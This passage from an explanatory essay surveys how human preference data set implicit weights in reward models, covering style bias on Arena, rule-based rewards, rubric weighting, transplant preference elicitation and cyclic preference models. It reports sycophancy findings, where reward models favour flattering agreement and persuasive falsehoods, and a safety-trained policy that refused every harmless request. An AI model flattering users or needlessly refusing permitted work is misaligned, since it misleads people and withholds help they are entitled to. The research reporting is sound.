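Real preference data also depend on which responses people compared. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences (the ways its paired responses differ) from its expressed preferences (the differences that predict which response people chose). If both responses in every pair rest on secular values, the choices can't show how much anyone cares about secular versus traditional ones.

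Annotators for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, were asked to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. Community Alignment's responses came from a single model asked for four answers with diverse values, and they differ mainly in content, such as whether they discuss social justice or offer practical steps. So PRISM gives a lot of information about the weight on refusing to answer, while Community Alignment gives more about the weight on particular values.

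Movva and colleagues find the differences without listing them in advance. They convert both responses to embeddings, subtract one from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the results. This small network rebuilds each difference from a few of its 32 features. A language model then describes what the pairs that activate each feature most strongly have in common. A separate logistic regression for each feature estimates how that feature affects a response's chance of winning, with the difference in word count held constant. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a related method that summarises the choices as written principles, which people can inspect for bias.

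Movva and colleagues applied their method to seven datasets, leaving out prompts with objectively correct answers. These are some of the effects they found:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
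| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Some weights change sign between datasets. Annotators for HH-RLHF preferred responses that refused unethical requests, while voters on Chatbot Arena usually preferred the response that complied. Jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Engineers often pool several datasets, so they partly set the weights through each dataset's share of the pool.

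The sustainability result shows that a weight can be misleading unless we look at the pairs behind it. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, most of the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability, and annotators seem to have disliked the digression. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since about three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to give lower scores to responses that discuss sustainability where it is relevant.

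These are correlations, as Movva and colleagues say, and a feature may win votes because of something that usually accompanies it. All the features together achieved about two thirds of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance, so the regressions miss some of what raters respond to. Because the analysis leaves out questions with right answers, it can't show how raters weigh accuracy against polish.

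### Instructions and raters

Companies shape the weights by writing priorities into the labelling instructions before raters see any pair. Lambert points to the instructions OpenAI published for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which contain pages of guidance on ranking responses by helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Companies rarely publish such documents, so outsiders usually can't tell which of a reward model's priorities came from the raters and which from their employer.

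In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, using an early logistic regression of human preferences on features of the responses. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, close to the roughly 72% predicted by a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

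No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, a weight of about 0.24 logits. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also raised the chance of winning.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. They had a language model judge whether the user's claims were valid and rate how much each response agreed with the user, from 0 to 6. The share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more exceeded the share in which it agreed less by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result in all three.

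When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. When the stakes for the user were higher, the margin was larger in Chatbot Arena (16.3 points, against 7.8 for low stakes) and smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9, against 12.5). These margins are not adjusted for other qualities, as they would be in a regression, so they may partly reflect friendliness or length.

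Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the differences partly to what each project asked of its raters. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers pretended to be the user, Chatbot Arena's voters judged answers to their own questions, and Community Alignment's annotators, from five countries, took part in a project on diverse values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend that engineers check how the data treat valid and invalid claims and reweight the examples before training, so that agreement isn't rewarded when the user needs correcting. That would be sensible, but the engineers, rather than the raters, would then decide how much agreement counts.

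Movva and colleagues went further and overruled some of the voters, in a way few people would object to. They trained a small reward model on Chatbot Arena votes and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2. It was right 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They then reversed the votes in the 1,000 comparisons where the preference against refusals was strongest, and a model trained on the edited votes was right 46.2% of the time. Accuracy on other skills stayed about the same.

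### What a rater can check

Raters can only weigh qualities they notice. Suppose a factual error lowers a response's score by 2 logits, but raters notice it only one time in four. When two responses differ only in that error, raters who notice it pick the correct response 88% of the time and the others pick it 50% of the time, so the correct response wins about 60% of comparisons overall. The fitted penalty for the error is therefore 0.39 logits instead of 2. If the response with the error is also better written, by an amount worth 1 logit, fully informed raters would choose the correct response 73% of the time, but these raters choose it only 38% of the time. The reward model would learn that the better writing outweighs the error, even though raters give the error more weight when they notice it.

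This is Xing's point about limited attention, except that judges are inattentive to only one quality. Being short of time affects their judgment of accuracy more than their judgment of polish, because they can see polish at a glance but may have to look something up to check accuracy.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Crowdworkers without internet access then chose between a response that corrected the user with an explanation and one that agreed persuasively. The researchers had used a reward model to pick the most convincing of 4,096 agreeing responses. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder to recognise. On the hardest ones, the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood higher 45% of the time.

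The crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. They presumably wanted the truth and couldn't always tell which response contained it. Adding raters with the same limits would only make the estimate of the wrong weight more precise. Giving raters more time, sources or expertise might change that weight.

### Length, formatting and tone

The most visible attempt to correct implicit weights is on Chatbot Arena's public leaderboard, since renamed Arena. The Bradley–Terry fit gives each chatbot a strength, and LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that ran the site, adds terms for style:

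log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ₁ × length difference + γ₂ × list difference + …

(These γs are style weights, unrelated to the γ in the tilting formula.) Each difference is relative. For length, it is (length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B), which LMSYS then normalises. Before normalisation, responses of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) differ by 0.02, while responses of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

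Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, so a one-unit increase in the normalised length difference raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold type were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists. An implicit weight therefore also depends on which other qualities the analyst measures.

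Holding style constant dropped Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

Scale AI, a data-labelling company, found similar tastes on its own chat platform, where it sometimes shows users two responses and asks which they prefer. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that responses 2,000 tokens shorter than their rival had a win rate of 20%, while those 2,000 tokens longer had a win rate of 67%. With length held constant, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 1st to 4th in the ranking and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th. Users also preferred responses that took longer to load, perhaps because a delay suggests careful thought. Most of these users were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a degree, so another population might have different tastes.

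Tone also affects people's judgments. According to Arena's *Sentiment Control*, very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and holding tone and emoji constant lowered the rank of Grok-3 and of an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to optimise for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Its fall in rank suggests that part of the gain from customisation came from style.

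More recent corrections address influences other than quality. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that, in a new kind of vote taken in the middle of ordinary chats, people favoured the response on the left and chatbots from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. The operators added a term to correct for each bias.

### Is a taste for style a bias?

Leaving the style terms out of the ranking gives style a weight of zero, which is a debatable choice. Readers may follow a list more easily than a dense paragraph, and a warm tone may be part of what they wanted. Arena found that very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask the chatbot to "roast" them, and a polite reply to that request is worse. Lambert makes a related point with two short poems about a goldfish, which have no correct answer that a rater could judge separately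 from their style.

Style can also correlate with substance. LMSYS acknowledges that a worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. The regression can attribute some of that quality to length, and the corrected ranking then penalises chatbots for being thorough. But a preference for style may rest on a mistake, such as assuming that a slow response is careful or that a long one is well researched. Someone who made the first assumption would presumably change their mind if they learned that a busy server caused the delay.

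All three explanations predict the same votes, so the regression can't distinguish between them. LMSYS plans randomised trials, which would help. Researchers could measure the effect of formatting alone by showing the same content with and without it. They would still need to find out whether people endorse that effect, for example by giving raters a fact-check of both responses and seeing who changes their vote. Raters would not endorse the position bias on Arena in such a test, though they would probably endorse a preference for readable lists.

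Even a preference that passes can cause problems in training, because a policy trained on a reward with a positive weight on length will keep adding words after readers want no more. The increase in lists that Wang and colleagues saw in their policies' responses may have started from such a preference.

A single weight also doesn't suit everyone. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer paragraphs to lists, despite a strong majority preference for lists. They gave each annotator a personal weight on this feature, learned from up to 16 of that person's conversations, which slightly improved predictions of the person's remaining choices. They personalised formatting because it seemed harmless, but advise more caution with political content, where matching each user's taste could create an echo chamber.

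## Can comparisons supply weights for dimensions scored separately?

When raters judge whole responses, the weights on accuracy, polish and safety are implicit in the reward model's network, where they are hard to see. Engineers can instead score each quality separately and add up the scores using explicit weights, which anyone can read and change. Engineers usually choose these weights themselves, but they can also use comparisons to fit them, which requires learning only a handful of weights instead of a whole reward model.

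### Why engineers keep the scores apart

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers marked errors in answers to factual questions. They agreed more about each kind of error than about which of two answers was better. A reward model for completeness picked the more complete answer 70.9% of the time, while a model of overall preferences picked the preferred answer 57.2% of the time. Separate scores also make faults easier to trace, because engineers can check which score went up if a policy starts padding its answers.

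Companies also have rules that they want a chatbot to follow exactly, and comparisons of whole replies are a clumsy way to teach them. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how some annotators ranking replies to messages about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people in other countries. The first policy the researchers trained on human safety comparisons refused every harmless request in their test set, because the data contained too few low-ranked refusals. If refusals had been scored separately, engineers could have changed one rule or weight without collecting new comparisons.

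The other attraction is control. Wu, Hu and colleagues trained their policy on

reward = 0.3 × relevance + 0.5 × factuality + 0.3 × completeness

Relevance adds 1 for each part of a sentence that is free of irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text and subtracts 1 for each part that isn't. Factuality adds or subtracts 1 for each sentence, and completeness is one score for the whole answer. The weights alone therefore don't show how much each quality counts. A faultless answer of three sentences, each with two parts, earns 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 for relevance and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for factuality, although factuality has the larger weight.

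The researchers then changed only the weight on relevance. According to their own reward models, the policies differed as follows:

| Weight on relevance | Sentence parts without a relevance error | Sentences without a factual error | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 64% | 76% | 24% shorter than with 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 51% | 82% | – |
| 0.2 | 43% | 86% | 11% longer than with 0.3 |

The best policy depends on how many correct facts a reader would give up for a more direct answer, which the scores don't measure. With the middle setting, the policy trained with separate scores made fewer errors of each kind than one trained on overall preferences. When crowdworkers compared the two on 200 questions, they preferred the policy trained with separate scores 61 times and the one trained on overall preferences 49 times, with 90 ties. Chance could easily produce that margin.

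Engineers could show raters answers from policies trained with different weights and keep the weights whose answers win most often, but every setting needs its own training run. Fitting the weights to comparisons before training the policy takes less compute.

### Fitting the weights

The logistic regression in the last section can fit the weights, once every output has a score on each criterion. Mu and colleagues use a different loss, the pairwise hinge loss:

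loss = average over pairs of max(0, 1 + reward of the worse output − reward of the better output)

A pair adds nothing to the loss if the better output leads by at least 1. Otherwise it adds 1 minus the lead.

Suppose the criteria are accuracy and polish, and we have two comparisons. In pair 1, the preferred output is 2 points more accurate and 1 point less polished. In pair 2, the preferred output is 3 points more polished and 1 point less accurate.

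| Weight on accuracy | Weight on polish | Lead in pair 1 | Lead in pair 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | −0.4 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Weights of 0.8 and 0.6 are the smallest that bring the loss to zero, so a fit with a slight penalty on large weights ends up near them. But the data allow a much wider range, since any weight on polish from one third to twice the weight on accuracy ranks both pairs correctly. More comparisons narrow the range. For example, if the rater also prefers one extra point of accuracy to one extra point of polish, polish must have the smaller weight.

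The hinge loss also ignores how often people choose each option. If many people judge the same pair, the loss is lowest when A's score is exactly 1 above B's, whether 51%, 73% or 99% of them prefer A. A logistic fit would give leads of about 0.04, 1.0 and 4.6 logits. So the hinge loss uses only which option is preferred, which suits data where each pair has a definite right answer.

Mu and colleagues had data of that kind, because their comparisons came from a written policy, not from people's preferences. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, the policy ranks a brief, polite refusal first, a judgemental refusal lower and an answer with forbidden content last. A language model wrote four responses of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts, and the policy determined their order. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to tune the automatic grader's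 instructions.

The grader estimates the probability that a statement about a response is true, for example that it contains a short apology or criticises the user. These probabilities, and some combinations of them, are the features. There are between 18 and 23 of them, depending on the kind of request, and the reward is

reward = helpfulness score + sum of (weight × feature)

where the helpfulness score comes from an ordinary reward model trained on human comparisons. Including it gives the weights a definite unit. If the helpfulness model scores a dangerous answer 3 points above a good refusal, the rules must favour the refusal by at least 4 points to bring that pair's loss to zero. A feature such as criticism of the user should end up with a negative weight. If every criterion describes something good, engineers can require positive weights, so that the fit can't penalise accuracy merely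 because the accurate answers in the data were dull.

With so few weights, the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each kind of request were enough. Members of the research team then judged the trained policies without knowing which was which:

| Policy | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
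| Human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rules with fitted weights | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues combine the two columns into an F1 score, the harmonic mean, which weights them equally. The model trained with the rules scores highest, at 97.1, against 91.7 for the model trained on human comparisons. But someone who thinks a percentage point of unsafe replies is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a percentage point of needless refusals would choose the model trained on human comparisons. The researchers fitted the weights, but they still had to make this trade-off in the written policy and the final measure.

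A weighted sum also can't enforce a rule absolutely. Each feature is a probability, so the weights cap how much the rules can subtract, but the helpfulness score has no cap. If training produces a dangerous answer with a much higher helpfulness score than any in the fitting data, that answer could still outscore a refusal. The transformed sums described earlier, which act as a logical "and", were one response to this kind of problem.

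### The judge's scale changes the weights

A criterion's influence depends on its weight and on how the judge uses its scale. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model judges whether a response meets a criterion, and the score is the log-odds it assigns to "yes". The reward gain Δ is the average score of responses that meet the criterion minus the average score of those that don't. Meeting a criterion with weight w adds wΔ to the reward on average.

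Suppose a judge scores the kettle answer on three criteria: whether it names the descaler, gives the waiting time and tells the user to rinse the kettle. The judge is very decisive about the first, with a gain of 16, and hesitant about the others, with gains of 4. If all weights are 1, an answer that only names the descaler gets 16 points and an answer that meets only the other two criteria gets 8, so the answer that meets fewer criteria wins.

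Fan and colleagues split one answer's lead over another into three parts. The first is the lead it would have if every gain equalled the average gain, which is 8 here. The second answer meets one more criterion, so this part puts it 8 points ahead. The next part corrects for the unequal gains and is (4 − 8) + (4 − 8) − (16 − 8) = −16, which leaves the second answer 8 points behind. The last part contains the judge's errors on individual answers and is zero in this example.

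Such differences are large in practice. With the small language model Mistral-7B as judge, gains on the PointRubric dataset averaged 22 with a standard deviation of 9. The judge's scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the unequal gains favoured the response that met more criteria, but 86.4% when they favoured the other response.

Fan and colleagues found that rescaling every criterion so that all gains equal 1 made the rankings worse, even though they used the true labels, which engineers wouldn't normally have. For Mistral-7B on PointRubric, the share of prompts whose responses were all ranked correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. It also fell for a stronger judge and on a second dataset, in one case by 15 points.

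Rescaling magnifies the judge's errors along with its signal. If the gain is 16 points on one criterion and 4 on another, an error of 2 points is an eighth of the first gain but half of the second, so after rescaling it counts four times as much on the second criterion. A judge's gains are probably small on the criteria that are hard for it to assess. If so, unequal gains reduce the effect of its least reliable scores on the reward, and making all criteria count equally adds noise.

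Fan and colleagues therefore leave the gains alone and limit extreme scores, which they call dual-centre clipping. For each prompt, they pool the scores of all responses on all criteria and split them into a low and a high group so that scores are as close as possible to their group's median. They then raise any score below the low group's median to that median, lower any score above the high group's median to that median, and average the results.

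Suppose one response scores 4, 6 and −6 on three criteria and another scores −5, −9 and 20. The second has the higher average because of a single very confident verdict. The three lowest scores, −9, −6 and −5, have a median of −6, and the three highest, 4, 6 and 20, have a median of 6. Clipping every score to the range from −6 to 6 leaves the first response's scores unchanged and changes the second's to −5, −6 and 6, so the first now has the higher average.

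Clipping raised the share of fully correct rankings by between 0.5 and 5.1 points over raw scores in all four combinations of judge and dataset. The effect was clearer in training, where Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks with each kind of reward, using three random seeds. The model's score on a writing benchmark rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with raw rewards and to 52.2 with clipped rewards. Like some of the bends discussed earlier, clipping limits the effect of a judge's overconfidence but doesn't measure what readers want.

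Fan and colleagues also tested whether weights improve accuracy. PointRubric gives hard criteria a weight of 3 and soft ones a weight of 1, and the test treated the order of the weighted totals as correct. Even so, these official weights lowered accuracy in four of ten settings, compared with equal weights, and left it unchanged in two. They also trained a small network that takes the judge's scores for a prompt and the type of each criterion, and outputs a positive weight for each criterion. They used the same hinge loss as Mu and colleagues. These learned weights raised accuracy in nine of the ten settings.

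| Judge and method | Equal weights | Official weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, raw scores | 75.82% | 75.82% | 76.20% |
| Mistral-7B, clipped scores | 80.23% | 79.85% | 81.65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, raw scores | 81.57% | 80.81% | 81.38% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, clipped scores | 81.00% | 81.38% | 82.92% |

The percentages imply that the test had about 520 prompts, so 0.19 points is one prompt. The official weights did harm on only two to five prompts in each of the four bad settings, and several of the improvements from learned weights are just as small. It is surprising that the official weights didn't help more, since they define the correct answer. One explanation is that a criterion's influence depends on both its weight and the judge's gain, which is how much the judge's score changes when quality on that criterion changes. A fit to comparisons can compensate for the gain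 because it uses the scores that the weights will multiply, so engineers who switch to a new judge should fit the weights again.

However, the benchmark's own formula generated the comparisons in this experiment. The learned weights moved closer to known weights with an uneven judge, which is easier than finding out how much people care about each criterion.

### Asking people for the weights

One way to get people's own weights is to question them directly. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, did this for six goals of the US system for allocating donor hearts. The goals were years of life gained per heart, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who get a transplant within a year, the transplant rates of two disadvantaged groups, and the distance that hearts travel.

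Earlier organ allocation studies, such as the kidney studies above, asked which of two patients should come first. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that this confuses means with ends, so they asked participants to compare results for the whole system. In one question, option B gained 10.4 years of life per heart and option A gained 9.7. Under B, 67.4% of patients without a transplant survived a year on the waiting list, compared with 53.5% under A. But B gave transplants to 57.2% of patients from socio-economically disadvantaged areas, compared with 62.6% under A. Participants could prefer either option or say that they were too close to call.

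Each answer rules out some weights. If accuracy has weight w and polish has weight 1 − w, someone who prefers one extra point of accuracy to one of polish must have w above 1/2. If the same person prefers two extra points of polish to one of accuracy, then 2(1 − w) is greater than w, so w is below 2/3. The algorithm picks its questions much as the polyhedral methods described earlier do.

This can stall before the weights are precise, so after 30 questions the algorithm switches to another method. Among all profiles whose squared values add up to 1, the one with the highest weighted sum has values in the same proportions as the weights, so a person's favourite profile gives their weights. The algorithm starts from a fine grid of such profiles and discards those ruled out by the earlier answers. It then has the person rank small samples and removes every profile that the ranking rules out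 as the favourite. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that this converges if the person makes no errors. In simulations with noisy answers, the combined algorithm had 30% less error than another algorithm that needed about as many questions.

The 26 people who finished, recruited through academic communities, answered about 40 questions each. Their average weights were:

| Goal | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
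|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplants for patients from disadvantaged areas | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance travelled | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The weights fitted to each person predicted 75.8% of answers to ten further random questions per person, or 80.0% excluding questions that participants had called too close. To test whether a weighted sum was adequate, the researchers gave language models the answers and explanations of the 13 participants who had written explanations. The models predicted at most 79.2% of these participants' answers, while the fitted weights predicted 82.3%. The difference is about four questions out of 130, so it is weak evidence that the participants' preferences were linear.

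Zilberstein and colleagues then trained an allocation policy on the average weights. In simulations with historical data, it achieved 95% of the elicited utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the existing US policy. A simple policy that gave each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life reached 92%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the other five weights. All three percentages are based on the elicited utility, so they measure how well each policy did by those weights and can't show whether the weights are right.

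The same approach could supply weights for a reward model. Raters would compare, for example, an answer scored 8 for accuracy and 5 for polish with one scored 6 and 9. They couldn't overlook an error, as the inattentive raters in the last section did, because the accuracy score would be on the screen. As in conjoint analysis, the designer could also vary the two qualities independently. But raters would need to know what an 8 for accuracy means and trust whoever gave it.

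Like the reward gain, weights obtained this way mean little without their scales. Zilberstein and colleagues converted each goal to a range from 0 to 1, so the 0.04 for distance is the value of going from the worst distance they allowed to the best. If they had made that range twice as wide, the same preferences would give distance nearly double the weight.

### Comparing the criteria themselves

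Another approach is to ask which of two criteria matters more, without showing any outputs. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask GPT-4.1 this question about every pair of criteria in a prompt's rubric. They ask about each pair in both orders and count a verdict only if the two answers agree. They set the ratio of criterion 1's importance to criterion 2's at a fixed number α if criterion 1 is judged more important, and at 1 if neither is.

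The weights come from the table of these ratios. If the ratios are consistent, exactly one set of weights summing to 1 reproduces them. If they conflict, the method uses the table's principal eigenvector as a compromise. If the conflicts are large, the model reviews its verdicts and keeps the new ones only if they are more consistent.

In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, the question is what the capital of France is, and the rubric rewards a correct answer, a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing scores 2/3, while a plain correct answer scores 1/3. Suppose the model ranks correctness above the other two criteria, which it ranks equally. If α is 2, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the two answers tie. If α is 3, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the correct answer wins. The comparisons provide only the order of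 importance. The size of the difference depends on α, which the researchers selected separately for each benchmark.

On six benchmarks of labelled preferences, these weights chose the preferred response 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than equal weights did, with the largest gain from 72.0% to 76.2%. The improvement was fairly stable for any α of 2 or more, so the exact value may not matter much for accuracy. But a language model generates the weights by estimating what matters for each prompt. The labelled preferences served only to choose the settings and check the result.

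Zilberstein and colleagues report that the US transplant network set weights for allocating lungs using pairwise comparisons of attributes, such as blood type and distance. Participants said which attribute was more important, all else being equal. These questions are quick to answer, but they don't specify how much the attributes differ. Whether distance matters more than blood type presumably depends on whether the difference is 50 miles or 2,000, so each participant has to imagine a figure.

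### Learning the criteria from preferences

Criteria have to be written before they can be weighted. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) use preference pairs for this step too in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*. A language model looks at a pair and writes criteria that explain why one response is better. A judge then applies these criteria to the same pair, and if it picks the wrong response, the model revises them and tries again.

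This produces many criteria with nearly the same meaning, so one quality would be credited repeatedly. Xie and colleagues therefore convert each criterion to an embedding and choose a small set whose embeddings point in directions as different as possible. Their measure gives two copies of one criterion the same value as a single copy. They repeat the process with new pairs until the set stops changing, then group the criteria under a few headings.

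The set of criteria stopped changing after 70 pairs. With these criteria, the language model Qwen3-8B scored 80.91% on RewardBench 2, while a reward model built on Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.20%. Xie and colleagues conclude that alignment signals are highly compressible. But Qwen3-8B was already a fairly good judge without the criteria, which improved its score by 6.54%. More plausibly, most of its ability to recognize good answers came from its earlier training, and the 70 pairs mainly supplied the criteria to apply.

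The method also has no numerical weights. The judge reads the criteria and picks a response, so the trade-off between conflicting criteria is hidden in a network, as it is with overall choices. Engineers could score responses on the learned criteria and fit weights to more comparisons, but then either step could go wrong. A criterion passes the test if it leads the judge to the preferred response, even if it wasn't the rater's reason. If raters chose an answer for its length, the model could attribute the choice to thoroughness.

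### What the fitted weights leave out

Fitting assigns weights only to the listed criteria, so any quality missing from the list gets a weight of zero. For example, the US allocation score for lungs gives priority to children, but none of the six goals in the heart study concerns children, so participants' answers could not show whether they cared about them. The researchers chose the goals with the help of clinical experts, and this choice may have affected the policy more than a change in the second decimal place of any weight would have.

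The weighted sum is an assumption too. The reader in the last section, who judges an answer by its weaker quality, could answer 40 questions carefully and get precise weights that don't describe their preferences. Zilberstein and colleagues defend the sum partly on practical grounds. They prove that if utilities can have any shape in which more is never worse, finding the best outcome for two people can take an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of goals. That is a good reason to assume some structure, but it isn't evidence that people's preferences follow a weighted sum. Researchers could use some extra questions to test a few alternatives, such as a penalty for falling below a minimum.

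Finally, somebody has to decide whose comparisons count. Relative to the mean weight, the 26 participants in the heart study disagreed most about biologically disadvantaged patients, where the mean was 0.10 and the standard deviation 0.16. Since no weight can be negative, a spread that wide means that a few people cared a great deal about these patients and most cared very little. Using the mean gives those few some influence, while the median would probably give them less. The participants came from academic communities. Patients waiting for a heart might have answered differently, and the same procedure would have fitted weights to their answers.

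## When does no single score fit the judgements?

A nonlinear score can describe a reader who judges an answer by its weaker quality, though a weighted sum can't. Some judgements, however, fit no score, linear or nonlinear. A reward model trained on them still gives every response a number, and people who see only those numbers may mistake the poor fit for a preference that levels off, or for careless raters.

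### A circle without noise

Suppose someone compares answers on accuracy, polish and brevity, and always picks the one that is better on more of these qualities.

| Answer | Accuracy | Polish | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A person could sensibly prefer whichever of two responses is better on at least two of accuracy, brevity and polish. If A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and polish, and C beats A on polish and brevity, this person will consistently prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No single score can fit these judgements, because A would have to score higher than itself.

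If all three pairs appear equally often, each answer wins half its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either answer winning in every pair. Repeating the comparisons would show that the person makes the same choices every time, but someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the person was indifferent between the answers, as on a plateau, and choosing at random.

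If A and C are compared only a tenth as often as the other pairs, the fit looks more informative but is worse. It puts A 2.2 logits above B and B 2.2 logits above C, so it predicts that A beats C 99% of the time, when in fact C always beats A.

Judgements can also fail to fit a score without forming a cycle. Say people pick A over B 88% of the time, B over C 88% and A over C 73%. The log-odds are about 2, 2 and 1, but if they were differences between scores, the third would be the sum of the first two, 4. Spreading the discrepancy of 3 evenly over the three pairs gives log-odds of 1, 1 and 2, which match scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. The remainder favours A over B, B over C and C over A by 1 logit each. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits preferences into linear and cyclic parts this way and notes that preferences with a cyclic part can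 still rank the options consistently, as they do here.

A Bradley–Terry fit to these choices gives the same scores as in the three-option example in the section on noisy choices, where A beat B 73% of the time and C 88% of the time. This is because the fit uses only each option's total number of wins, which is the same in both datasets. An analyst who noticed that A beats C less often than the scores predict could easily blame careless raters.

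### Comparing vectors instead of scores

To represent circles, a model has to give each response more than one number. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose the General Preference Model. In its simplest form, each response has two numbers, x and y, and

log-odds that A beats B = (x of A × y of B) − (y of A × x of B)

The formula is skew-symmetric. Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the log-odds, so a response ties with itself. If A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87), the log-odds are 0.87 for A over B, for B over C and for C over A, so the first response in each pair wins 70% of the time. If y is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to the difference between the x values, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

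The full model adds up the contributions of several such pairs of numbers, with weights that depend on the prompt. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the formula to a generalisation of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility that allows circular preferences. The network processes each response once, so comparing every pair among eight responses takes 8 runs, while a model that processes two responses together needs 28.

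Zhang and colleagues built four datasets in which preferences run in a circle, for example from honesty to truthfulness to helpfulness and back. Their model predicted every choice correctly, while Bradley–Terry models got 50% to 63% right. They compare the Bradley–Terry results with random guessing, but a single score can get at most 67% right, because any strict ranking of three options in a circle matches two of the three pairs. The test shows that their model can represent circular preferences if they exist.

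On RewardBench, whose pairs come from ordinary tasks, the vector model scored 82.3% to Bradley–Terry's 74.9% with a small base model, and 91.9% to 90.6% with a larger one. These gains may not come from modelling circular preferences, since a more flexible model can help for other reasons. Policies trained on the vector model also beat a reference chatbot more often, according to an AI judge. But by the third round of training their answers were longer, and their win rate was lower than Bradley–Terry's in all four settings once the benchmark corrected for length.

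Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, identify a weakness in the vector model. Suppose a fourth answer, D, is better than A, B and C, which still form a circle. With two numbers per response, we can draw each response as an arrow from the centre of a clock face, and it beats any response less than half a turn clockwise from it. A, B and C can only form a circle if their arrows spread all the way round the face, so D cannot beat all three. With more numbers per response, the model can represent D, but Huang and colleagues prove that, however many numbers we fix per response, there are some circles for which the model cannot represent an answer that beats every member.

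Their hybrid model therefore adds an ordinary score:

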